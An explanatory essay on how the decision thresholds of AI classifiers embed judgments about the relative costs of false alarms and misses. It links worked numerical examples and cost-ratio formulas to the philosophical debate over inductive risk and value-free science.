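# Value judgments in the decision thresholds of AI systems

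## How a classifier turns a score into a decision

A classifier is a computer system that assigns a case to a category. For example, a camera system may classify what it detects as "person" or "not a person", and other classifiers match faces against police photographs or flag requests to a chatbot as harmful. The evidence is often unclear, as when a figure stands half behind a tree at dusk, but the system still has to give an answer. Most classifiers do this in two steps. The system first gives the case a score, a number that tends to be higher for cases that belong to the category. It then compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that somebody chose. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system treats the case as positive (a person), and otherwise as negative.

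MegaDetector, a free Microsoft model that finds animals, people and vehicles in wildlife camera photographs, works this way. *Output Format*, a page of the model's documentation, shows a sample record of a "person" detected with a confidence score of 0.81. The default threshold is 0.2, so the system keeps this detection. If the figure behind the tree scored 0.25, the system would report a person at the default threshold but an empty frame at 0.3, the top of the range that most projects use for animals.

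Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the animal-detection model tells users to raise the threshold if they care more about a clean set of images than about finding every animal, and to lower it if missing an animal would be worse than checking some extra pictures. Mistakes on a road have different consequences. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that a false alarm may cause a needless slowdown, while a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision. A threshold that suits a wildlife survey could therefore be terrible for a car, even if both cameras ran the same model. This raises the question of whether anyone can choose a threshold without making a value judgment about which mistakes matter more. The philosopher Richard Rudner put a version of this question to scientists in 1953, when he asked what it takes to accept a hypothesis.

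### From an image to a yes or no

A photograph enters the system as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The model is a formula that turns those numbers into a score. Its internal constants, called weights, come from training: an algorithm adjusts them until the scores fit a large set of examples that people have labelled. In the simplest common model, logistic regression, the formula is short enough to write down. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give it as

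s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w·x + b

Here x is the list of input features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and b to get z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1. If z is 0, the score is 0.5, and if z is −1.1, the score is about 0.25. An image detector replaces the single sum with a neural network, which has 2.3 million weights even in the compact version of MegaDetector. The detector proposes many boxes per picture and gives each one its own score, still between 0 and 1.

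The system then compares the score s(x) with a threshold, usually written τ, and outputs "positive" if s(x) ≥ τ and "negative" if s(x) < τ. Bandeira and colleagues note that logistic regression without this last step is not, strictly speaking, a classifier, because it stops at a probability. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a chapter of the user guide to the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, makes the same division. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, and choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. The library uses a threshold of 0.5 unless the user changes it, but the chapter calls such fixed rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It gives the example of a model that helps physicians find tumours. Because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a further test, the physicians may want to flag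 patients whose scores are far below 0.5.

A score of 0.81 means an 81 percent chance that the figure is a person only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match frequencies. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard illustration that about 80 percent of the cases a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 are positive. It adds that modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated. Scores also do not carry over from one model to the next. Version 5 of MegaDetector produces a very different range of confidence values from version 4, and the developers tell users in the user guide not to reuse their old thresholds.

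Developers can correct calibration after training. They take labelled cases that the model has not seen, compare its scores with the true frequencies, and fit a second formula that adjusts the scores without changing the model. This correction may fail when conditions differ from those in training. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of such changes, reports that they often break a detector's calibration, so that wrong detections can get high scores and correct ones low scores. Even well-calibrated scores may not be useful. If 1 percent of images show a person, a system that gives every image a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which images show a person.

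### Two thresholds for one model

A yes-or-no system can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or false alarm, is a case outside the category that the system flags, such as a bush that it reports as a person. A false negative, or miss, is a case in the category that the system fails to flag.

Raw counts of these mistakes depend on how many cases there are, so engineers usually work with rates. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Neither rate reflects the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are positive.

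In an invented example, a camera system examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, meaning they show a person. The base rate is therefore 1 percent. The operators are considering two thresholds, a lower one (A) and a higher one (B). The last column of the table shows a system that never flags anything.

| | Threshold A (lower) | Threshold B (higher) | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught, of 100 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
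| People missed | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The model has the same weights at A and B, and each case gets the same score at both. All 70 people whom the system catches at B are among the 90 it catches at A, and all 99 false alarms at B are among the 990 at A. The decision differs only for the 911 cases whose scores lie between the two thresholds. Of those, 20 show a person and 891 do not.

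Because the base rate is low, most flags are false at both A and B. The false positive rate at B is only 1 percent, but 99 of the 169 flags, or 59 percent, are false. At A, 92 percent are false. If half of the 10,000 cases showed a person, the same rates at A would give 4,500 catches and 500 false alarms, so only 10 percent of flags would be false.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is not enough to choose between A and B. It is 98.7 percent at B and 90 percent at A, but a system that never reports anyone is more accurate than both, at 99 percent (last column).

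Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) revisits the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley issued in 1884 for 18 regions of the United States. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast "no tornado" 2,680 times. He advertised that 96.6 percent of his forecasts were correct, which was true. A critic named Gilbert replied that anyone could reach 98.2 percent by forecasting no tornado every time. Such a forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley's 72 false alarms can also be reported in two very different ways. They gave him a false positive rate of only 2.6 percent, but they made up 72 percent of his tornado warnings, a figure that *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR,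 calculates from the same counts.

Accuracy fails here because it counts every mistake equally. Threshold A produces 1,000 errors and B produces 129, but these totals don't distinguish needless alerts from people nobody saw. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy therefore treats the two as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) objects that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Accuracy is still widely used. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, appearing in more than half of the papers.

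Other standard measures don't settle the operators' choice, because they rank A and B differently. Balanced accuracy averages the true positive rate with the share of negative cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged. Scikit-learn's tuning tool maximises it by default, and A scores higher on it, by 90 percent to 84.5. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, and B scores higher on it, by 0.52 to 0.15. Each formula has a weighting of the two errors built into it, so choosing a formula also means choosing a weighting, though less visibly.

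### The operating curve

A and B are two of many possible thresholds. To see them all at once, engineers draw a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and mark one point for each threshold. These points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar signal detection. Each point is called an operating point and shows the system's two rates at that threshold.

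The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the system flags more cases and drops none, so the point can only move up or to the right. In the invented example it passes through B, at 1 percent across and 70 percent up, and later through A, at 10 percent across and 90 percent up. It ends at the top right, where the system flags everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line between those two corners. A perfect model would reach the top left corner, catching every person it should and raising no false alarms.

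A better model has a higher curve. Imagine that the developers retrain the system on more night-time images, and that it can now catch 90 people with only 99 false alarms. The new operating point beats A, with as many catches and far fewer false alarms, and it beats B, with more catches and no more false alarms. Nobody needs to weigh misses against false alarms to prefer it, provided that either mistake is bad at all. But the new model also has a whole curve of possible thresholds, and somebody still has to pick a point on it. (Curves can also cross. One model may then be better for people who mainly fear misses, and the other for people who mainly fear false alarms, so that even the choice of model depends on the weighting.)

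Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the ROC curve without changing the curve itself. In an example from scikit-learn, an insurance company's model has a threshold of 0.5 in one version and about 0.02 in the other. Both versions have the same scores and ROC curve but make different decisions.

Taylor and colleagues tested how an object detector's threshold, set on clear daytime road images, worked at night. They aimed to miss no more than 20 percent of the objects in an image, but with the daytime threshold the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Without retraining it, they set new thresholds for night images, which brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector was worse at telling objects from background in the dark, and changing the threshold could only trade misses for false alarms.

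They counted false alarms per image because a detector can propose any number of boxes in a picture, so there is no fixed list of negative cases. A detector can also fail to propose a box where there is a person. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that such a miss has no score. No threshold can therefore recover it.

One common rule picks the threshold whose point on the curve lies closest to the top left corner. In the invented example that favours A, at a distance of 0.14 against 0.30 for B. The rule treats a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false alarms as equally bad, though in this example the first is one person and the second is 99. Accuracy, however, is higher at B. On the graph, lines joining points of equal accuracy have a slope equal to the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones, as *Evaluating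 utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) sets out. Here that slope is 99, so when moving from B to A raises the false positive rate by 9 points, the true positive rate would have to rise by 891 points to keep accuracy level, and it rises by only 20. When positive cases are rare, maximising accuracy pushes the threshold up, towards flagging almost nothing.

Bandeira and colleagues conclude that the ROC curve does not determine a unique threshold, and that the threshold is "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". The system catches 90 people at A with 990 false alarms, and 70 at B with 99. These are facts about the model and the cases it scored, and anyone with the labelled images can check them. Whether finding 20 more people is worth 891 more false alarms is a judgment that depends on what happens to a person the system misses and who has to deal with the false alarms. The images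 don't contain that information. If the scores are calibrated, a short formula can then turn the judgment into a threshold.

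## The argument that accepting a claim requires a value judgment

Scientists face a version of the camera operators' problem. Their evidence for a hypothesis is never complete, yet at some point they accept the hypothesis or reject it. According to the value-free ideal, moral, social and practical values should play no part in that step. Philosophers call these non-epistemic values, to separate them from values such as accuracy that serve the search for truth. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that nobody can do science this way. (*Qua* means "in the role of".)

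Rudner thought the usual arguments against the ideal were weak. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose research problems partly by what they care about and have biases like everyone else. Defenders could reply that choosing a problem comes before testing anything, and that a good scientist tries to keep biases out of the results. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment in the testing itself.

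### Rudner's argument and Hempel's four outcomes

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".
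5. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Suppose tests leave a 5 percent chance of error in both cases (the figure is invented). A manufacturer that ships 100 such batches of buckles should expect about five defective ones and some annoyed customers, whereas five lethal batches of the drug would be a catastrophe. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but it is strong enough to justify accepting only the hypothesis about the buckles.

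Rudner meant the point to apply well beyond factories. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought about the question in those terms. Researchers also have to decide how sure to be when they use ordinary statistical tests. They pick a significance level beforehand, which limits how often the test will report an effect when there is none. The usual levels include 5 percent and 1 percent, and Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them.

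Rudner's claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, not what scientists think about when they accept one. A researcher may use the 5 percent significance level out of habit and never think about anyone's health. Rudner thought that weighing errors unconsciously left part of the method "scientifically out of control".

Rudner credited Russell Ackoff, the statistician Abraham Wald, and the philosopher C. West Churchman, who had already published a version of the argument in 1948. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) note in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that Wald had set out a general mathematical framework for finding the best statistical decision rule in 1942, and that Churchman discussed it in some detail.

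The argument's current name comes from another philosopher, Carl Hempel. Hempel, in *Science and Human Values*, considered what can happen when scientists follow a rule for accepting hypotheses. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with Rudner's drug:

| | The drug is safe | The drug is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "the drug is safe" | Correct: patients get a good drug | Mistake: patients die |
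| Reject "the drug is safe" | Mistake: the company destroys a good drug | Correct: the company stops a lethal drug |

Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the possibility of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Any rule that accepts claims without certainty carries this risk, and a rule that completely prevents one mistake makes the other as common as it can be. For example, a company that never accepts that a drug is safe will never sell a harmful drug, but it will also never sell a safe one. To prefer one rule to another, someone has to judge how good or bad it is to accept or reject a claim when it is true and when it is false.

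### Direct and indirect roles for values

If values may affect what scientists accept, a drug company might conclude that its product is safe because it wants the product to be safe. Heather Douglas, whose work from 2000 onwards did much to revive the argument, tries to prevent this by separating two roles for values. In a direct role, a value stands in for evidence, as when an executive believes that a drug is safe because a recall would be ruinous. In an indirect role, a value only sets how much evidence is enough, as when a regulator asks for more tests because a mistake could kill. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas writes that "[v]alues cannot act in place of evidence", and she permits only the indirect role when scientists judge evidence.

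Her everyday examples are hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms try to miss as few heart attacks as possible, so they accept many false alarms. Courts mainly try to avoid convicting the innocent, so they let some guilty people go. Both decide how much evidence to require by considering how harmful each kind of error would be, and then check whether the test results or testimony meet that standard.

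Douglas expects this restriction to prevent wishful thinking because a value used indirectly cannot change which conclusion the evidence supports. The regulator's fear of deaths increases the evidence needed for a verdict of "safe", but enough good tests will provide it, even if the regulator dislikes the company. Douglas grants that values may have no role left when almost no uncertainty remains.

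Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, finds the talk of roles misleading because the values themselves are different. Scientists may consider how good or bad it would be to believe a claim if it is true and if it is false, but not how good it would be for the claim to be true. For example, a patient who has cancer is better off believing it, but this does not mean that having cancer is good.

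Some critics doubt that the direct and indirect roles of values can be kept separate. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) ask how far values in the indirect role may move the threshold for accepting a claim. If researchers lower it enough, they can confirm almost anything. The critics cite a 2011 demonstration by Simmons and colleagues, in which lax error control produced evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. If researchers raise the threshold enough, no evidence will ever count, which suits people who deny well-established science. In both cases, the outcome is the same as if researchers had let their wishes decide. The critics then pose a dilemma. If concern for truth alone limits how far the threshold may move, the position amounts to the value-free ideal, but if nothing limits it, the indirect role becomes the direct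 one.

Thresholds that accept every claim or none are a real problem because they ignore the evidence, just as a camera system that flags everything or nothing ignores the picture. The dilemma is less convincing for thresholds between these extremes. Kaivanto and Steel show that someone who has stated how bad each outcome would be, and the probabilities involved, can use a standard model to calculate the best threshold. Anyone who wants a different threshold then has to defend different values or probabilities, which other people can dispute. This limits how far the threshold can move, but the limit does not come from concern for truth alone.

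Douglas's distinction rules out treating a wish as evidence, but it does not limit how seriously someone weighs each kind of error. A drug company could sincerely believe that withholding a good drug is a disaster, mainly because of the lost sales, and ask for a low standard of evidence on those grounds. The distinction permits this reasoning, so a greedy or callous weighting of the errors needs a separate moral objection.

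### Levi's objection

Rudner's drug example conflates believing that the drug is safe with giving it to patients. Isaac Levi objected to this step in 1960. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but denied that accepting one means choosing to act on it. He argued that people can accept a hypothesis without having any practical goal in mind.

Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, sides with Levi, using Rudner's own drug case. A scientist may accept that the drug is harmless, plan to test it further and still refuse to support its general use. Whether the evidence is good enough for belief is a separate question from whether it is good enough to risk lives on, and the answer to the second can differ between uses of the drug.

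Levi conceded that scientists need minimum probabilities for accepting hypotheses, but he denied that their own preferences, or those of the people they serve, must determine these minimums. They could instead come from what he called the canons of inference, general standards that a person adopts by becoming a scientist. Adopting them may itself be a value judgment, but after that, in words that Audi quotes, the scientist "need make no further value judgments". Such a scientist would not ask for more evidence about the drug than about the buckles merely because lives depend on the drug. In 1960, Levi left open whether the canons would give every investigator the same minimum.

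Levi expanded on his view in a 1962 article, which Henschen (2021) reconstructs in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*. Levi's ideal scientist wants only the truth, has no favourite among the competing hypotheses and regards no mistake as more serious than another. Guarding against one kind of mistake usually makes the other more common, so this ideal seems impossible to meet. Levi's solution was to let the scientist suspend judgment. If a test does not reject the hypothesis that a chemical is harmless, the scientist doesn't have to conclude that it is. Failing to detect a real danger is then not a mistake, because the scientist has asserted nothing false. The only remaining choice is how strictly to guard against false discoveries. Levi called this a "degree of caution" and did not think it involved values of Rudner's kind.

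Henschen's main example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider reported discovering in 2012. One of the two teams required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it about once in 3.4 million tries, and the other was stricter still. Henschen gives mostly technical reasons for such strict thresholds. Searching in many places at once makes flukes more likely, the statistical models might have been slightly wrong, and a false discovery would have misdirected later research.

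This case favors Levi, and Rudner's phrase "in the typically ethical sense" fits it badly. But the physicists did weigh errors, since they treated a false discovery as much worse than a delayed one. Magnus argues that nobody can avoid such weighing, because people want both to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods, and the theory of knowledge cannot settle how much of one aim to give up for the other. Choosing how cautious to be therefore looks like a value judgment, although perhaps one about the progress of physics rather than anyone's welfare.

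Douglas gives a different answer in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009), the introduction to her book on science and policy. She agrees that values should not dictate beliefs, but points out that making a claim is an action. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that this action brings only the duties of a speaker, so researchers owe their readers an honest account of their methods and uncertainties, and the officials who turn the findings into policy must weigh the harms. That division of labour seems fair when officials have the time and skill to examine the uncertainties, but less convincing when a toxicologist has to tell a mayor by the end of the day whether the water is safe to drink.

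### Consensus and the scientist's job

Even if scientists can adjust their standards to the stakes, Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that doing so would weaken the justification of scientific conclusions and make agreement harder to reach. Suppose one team accepts a hypothesis at the 1 percent level, while another accepts a different hypothesis at 5 percent because it worries more about missing an effect. Readers would be wrong to treat the two results as equally well supported. A dispute might also end too early, because one side's values decided it before anyone had collected the data that could settle it. The critics say that evidence tends to bring scientists together in the long run, but that social values have no comparable test, and the most influential groups could pass off their own values as scientific fact.

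The critics also deny that the usual thresholds are arbitrary, noting that social scientists with opposed politics use the same 5 percent significance level. They attribute differences in thresholds between fields, such as particle physics and psychology, to factors like sample size and the share of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç give the example of a study of whether a drug raises women's risk of breast cancer. The researchers loosen the significance level from 5 to 9 percent because they think missing a real risk would be worse than a false alarm. The critics say the result is more false alarms and less knowledge about the drug. But the researchers would also detect more real risks, which is why they chose the looser level. Whether women are better off depends on how bad each mistake is, which is the weighting the critics wanted to keep out. Keeping to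 5 percent doesn't remove this weighting, since researchers would then tolerate the same rate of false alarms for breast cancer as for belt buckles.

The worry about comparing studies is harder to dismiss. Researchers who adjust their thresholds would at least have to report results in enough detail for readers to apply a common standard. Douglas predicts the opposite about consensus. She argues that values already divide scientists, as in the dispute over whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, and that stating them openly would show where scientists disagree. Where people share values, as they largely do about experiments on human subjects, they should find it easier to agree on how to do the science. Both predictions are plausible, and neither side in this exchange offers measurements that would decide between them.

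Henschen makes a related argument that, without the value-free ideal, scientists could not criticise a drug study for serving its sponsor. He cites a finding that only 5 percent of published reports on new drugs were unfavourable when the developer had paid for them, compared with 38 percent when the sponsor was independent. Douglas can still condemn much of what might produce such a gap. She can object, for example, that a company that buries bad results is letting its wish for sales take the place of evidence.

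The philosopher John Norton (2021) makes two objections to Rudner's argument in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. The first is that scientists rarely face hypotheses about lethal drugs or runaway chain reactions. Niels Bohr, for example, could hardly have demanded more evidence for his 1913 model of the atom on the grounds that it would one day help others build nuclear weapons. The second, more serious objection is that Rudner's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "scientist". In a narrow sense, scientists investigate nature and report what the evidence supports, while in a broader sense they also hire staff, dispose of laboratory waste and advise governments. Norton thinks ethical questions arise only in the broader role, when accepting a hypothesis will have consequences in society. He concludes that scientists make ethical judgments as members of society, not as scientists.

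Bohr's atom counts against Rudner, who said that "any" hypothesis requires a value judgment. It counts less against Douglas, who limits her claim to research with foreseeable effects on people. On the scientist's role, she replies that often nobody else can do the weighing. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was infinitesimally small. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger. Norton could accept this, since he already counts advising the Manhattan Project as part of the broader role. He and Douglas would presumably want Bethe to take the same care, and much of their disagreement is about where a scientist's job ends.

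### From scientists to classifiers

Rudner said that his examples, a drug and a batch of belt buckles, came from industrial quality control. This weakens his argument about science, because an inspector who accepts a batch also releases it from the factory, whereas a scientist may accept a claim without acting on it. The examples strengthen the argument when it is applied to classifiers, because engineers connect a deployed classifier to an action in much the same way. A car brakes when the score for "pedestrian" reaches the threshold, and a chatbot refuses a request when the score for "harmful" is high enough.

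Levi identified an unstated premise in Rudner's argument, that accepting a hypothesis means choosing to act on it for some purpose. This premise is doubtful for physicists, but it holds for a deployed classifier because engineers have built the system to act on its outputs.

Objections that depend on separating belief from action are therefore much weaker here. A physicist who is unsure about a particle can suspend judgment and wait for more data, but a self-driving car is still moving when its software can't confidently identify a figure in the road. If the car carries on, it does what it would have done had the road been clear. Designers can add a middle option, such as slowing down or passing a case to a human reviewer, but this is also an action with its own drawbacks, and somebody has to choose the scores that trigger it.

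Norton's condition for an ethical question is that accepting the claim has consequences in society. The car meets this condition whenever it brakes for someone or fails to. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish the standards for drawing a conclusion from the amount of evidence that justifies acting towards a particular goal, and they confine social and moral values to the choice of action. The threshold for braking is a standard for action, so someone could reject Rudner's claims about science and still agree that this threshold requires a value judgment.

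An engineer who imitates Levi's scientist by committing to a single threshold, say 0.5, for every system still makes a value judgment. If the scores are calibrated, using that threshold to detect pedestrians amounts to judging a needless slowdown and an unseen pedestrian equally bad, which is a poor judgment.

Douglas's ban on the direct role of values also applies to AI systems. A carmaker may raise the threshold for braking because needless braking causes rear-end collisions, but wanting the car to sell does not justify reporting a lower rate of missed pedestrians than it measured.

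But people can set or use a threshold without weighing the errors. Magnus describes technicians who follow a laboratory procedure without knowing what trade-offs it contains, and people who rely on proprietary software that they cannot inspect. The trade-off may come from an institution, from earlier designers, or from an engineer cutting corners to meet a deadline. In the engineer's case, it need not match anybody's values. Kaivanto and Steel also report the point that people choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, so nobody can infer a motive from the number. A biologist who leaves MegaDetector at its default threshold may never have thought about missed animals, but the default still affects how many the survey misses.

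Rudner's argument works for classifiers because a score leads automatically to an action. He and Levi disagreed about whether accepting a hypothesis is anything like that, so the case of classifiers also doesn't prove Rudner right about science. Levi could be right about what it takes to accept that the Higgs boson exists, even though every braking threshold needs a moral weighting.

Even within engineering, some claims look more like the physicist's. When Taylor and colleagues measured how many objects their detector missed at night, they did not have to decide how bad it is to miss a pedestrian. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*, wanted scientists only to assign probabilities and leave accepting or rejecting hypotheses to others. A classifier could likewise output only its score, but a car using it would still need a rule for when to brake.

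## How a threshold encodes the relative cost of errors

We can work out when the car should brake from the probability p that the figure in the road is a person and how bad each mistake would be. C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, where "cost" covers any kind of harm, including injury and wasted time. For simplicity, we first assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

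A car that brakes makes a mistake only if nobody is there, which has a probability of 1 − p, so braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. A car that drives on makes a mistake only if somebody is there, so driving on has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Braking is therefore better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

The two sides are equal at exactly one probability, which is the best threshold for calibrated scores:

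t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. At those costs, the college should support a student with a 10 percent chance of dropping out, even though that student will probably stay.

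The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten would not change it. Inverting the formula gives (1 − t)/t, the cost ratio at which a threshold t already in use would be the best choice.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | One miss is as bad as nine false alarms |
| 0.5 | 1 | A miss and a false alarm are equally bad |
| 0.99 | 1/99 | One false alarm is as bad as 99 misses |

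In Douglas's examples, emergency rooms belong near the top of this table and courts near the bottom.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated score already reflects it. A vague shape on a motorway at night should get a lower score than the same shape outside a school, but the score at which the car brakes can stay the same.

Some designers state their cost ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to allocate a donated kidney in the normal order or outside it. The paper defines the threshold as 1/(1 + β), where β is the cost ratio, so the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.1 as β rises from 0.1 to 9. It evaluates the system at seven values of β across that range, so a reader who disagrees with one weighting can look up the results for another.

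### When correct decisions also have costs

Braking for a real pedestrian still delays the passengers, and catching a fraudster may save money beyond the payment in question. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, allows for this by giving each of the four possible outcomes its own cost:

t = (c10 − c00) / [(c10 − c00) + (c01 − c11)]

In each term, the first digit is the decision (1 for flagging) and the second is the truth (1 for a positive case), so c10 is the cost of a false alarm and c01 is the cost of a miss. A benefit counts as a negative cost. The differences c10 − c00 and c01 − c11 measure how much worse a mistake is than the correct decision in the same case. If correct decisions cost nothing, c00 and c11 are zero and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

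The extra terms can change what a threshold means. Flores and colleagues discuss screening for prostate cancer, where a miss may lead to death and treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Suppose, for simplicity, that a missed cancer always kills and that treatment always causes dysfunction, in ill and healthy men alike. If death has a cost of 1 and dysfunction a cost of d, Elkan's formula gives a threshold of d. Doctors who treat at a threshold of 0.5 are therefore acting as if dysfunction were half as bad as death. The two mistakes are still equally bad, as under the simpler formula, because a man whose cancer is missed avoids the side effects of treatment. But someone who knew only the threshold could easily take "equally bad" to mean that dysfunction is as bad as death.

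Elkan also warns that all four costs should be measured from the same baseline. A cost table published with a well-known German loan dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The 1 is a profit that the bank failed to make, so it belongs in the table as a gain on repaid loans. This correction doesn't change the threshold, because the difference in cost between the wrong and right decisions stays the same for each type of applicant. With either table, the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting. The correction does change the totals, since four repaid loans leave the bank 8 better off than one case of each of the four outcomes, whereas the published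 table puts the difference at 6.

### What choosing A over B implies

In the invented camera system, 100 of 10,000 cases show a person. Threshold A misses 10 people and raises 990 false alarms, while threshold B misses 30 and raises 99. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as r units, the total harm is 990 + 10r under A and 99 + 30r under B. A does less harm when 20r is more than 891, or r is more than 44.55. Operators who prefer A are therefore acting as if a missed person were at least about 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

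Of the 911 cases between the two thresholds, 20 show a person, or 2.2 percent. A threshold of 0.022 implies the same cost ratio of about 45.

If a false alarm takes a guard two minutes to check, choosing A means about an hour and a half of checking for each extra person found. A mountain rescue team would probably accept that, but a biologist counting hikers on a trail probably wouldn't.

Choosing A implies only a range of cost ratios. If the operators could also have flagged everything, with 9,900 false alarms and no misses, then choosing A implies a ratio between about 45 and 891. Choosing B over both A and a system that never flags anything implies a ratio between 1.4 and 45. More closely spaced thresholds would narrow these ranges. This method needs only counts of errors, so it works even when the scores are not probabilities.

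### Weightings inside standard settings

Many developers never write down a cost ratio. They use a standard cut-off or pick the threshold that does best on a standard measure, and either choice implies a cost ratio.

A cut-off of 0.5 has an implied ratio of 1. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms are designed for high accuracy and so use this cut-off implicitly. In the camera example, a ratio of 1 is so low that never flagging anyone beats both A and B, which is why the system that missed all 100 people had the highest accuracy.

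Youden's index, a common way of setting thresholds for medical tests, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Maximising it gives the same threshold as maximising balanced accuracy, the default in scikit-learn's tuning tool. W. J. Youden wrote in the 1950 article introducing the index that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half of all cases are positive. In the camera example, one more missed person lowers the true positive rate by 1/100, but one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by only 1/9,900. Maximising the index therefore treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it selects A.

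The ratio also changes with how common the disease is. If a quarter of patients have it, the index treats one miss as equal to three false alarms. If three quarters have it, the index treats one false alarm as equal to three misses. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who takes a missed lung cancer less seriously in men because more men have the disease. Smits objects to using the index by default, but it can still suit mass screening, where few people are ill and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor.

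*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), for example, picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy and states that this assumes catching AI images and clearing human ones are equally important. It adds that a newsroom checking for fakes might accept more false alarms in order to catch more fakes. By Smits's argument, giving these two rates equal importance makes the two mistakes equally bad only if half of the images are AI-made. If one in 100 is AI-made, missing one AI image counts as much as wrongly flagging 99 human ones.

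Developers can introduce the same weighting before anyone sets a threshold. When positive cases are rare, they often delete negative examples from the training data until the two groups are the same size. Elkan proves how this affects a classifier whose scores are correct probabilities for its training data. At a 1 percent base rate, a cut-off of 0.5 after such deletion is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.01 on the original scores, which again implies a ratio of 99. He also argues that common learning methods respond only weakly to rebalancing, and recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the threshold. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, describe a fallback for users who cannot state their costs. They set the cost of an error on the rare class by how much rarer it is, which at the same base rate also gives 99. Rarity is a poor guide to harm, though,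 because a spam message is equally annoying whether spam is rare or common in an inbox.

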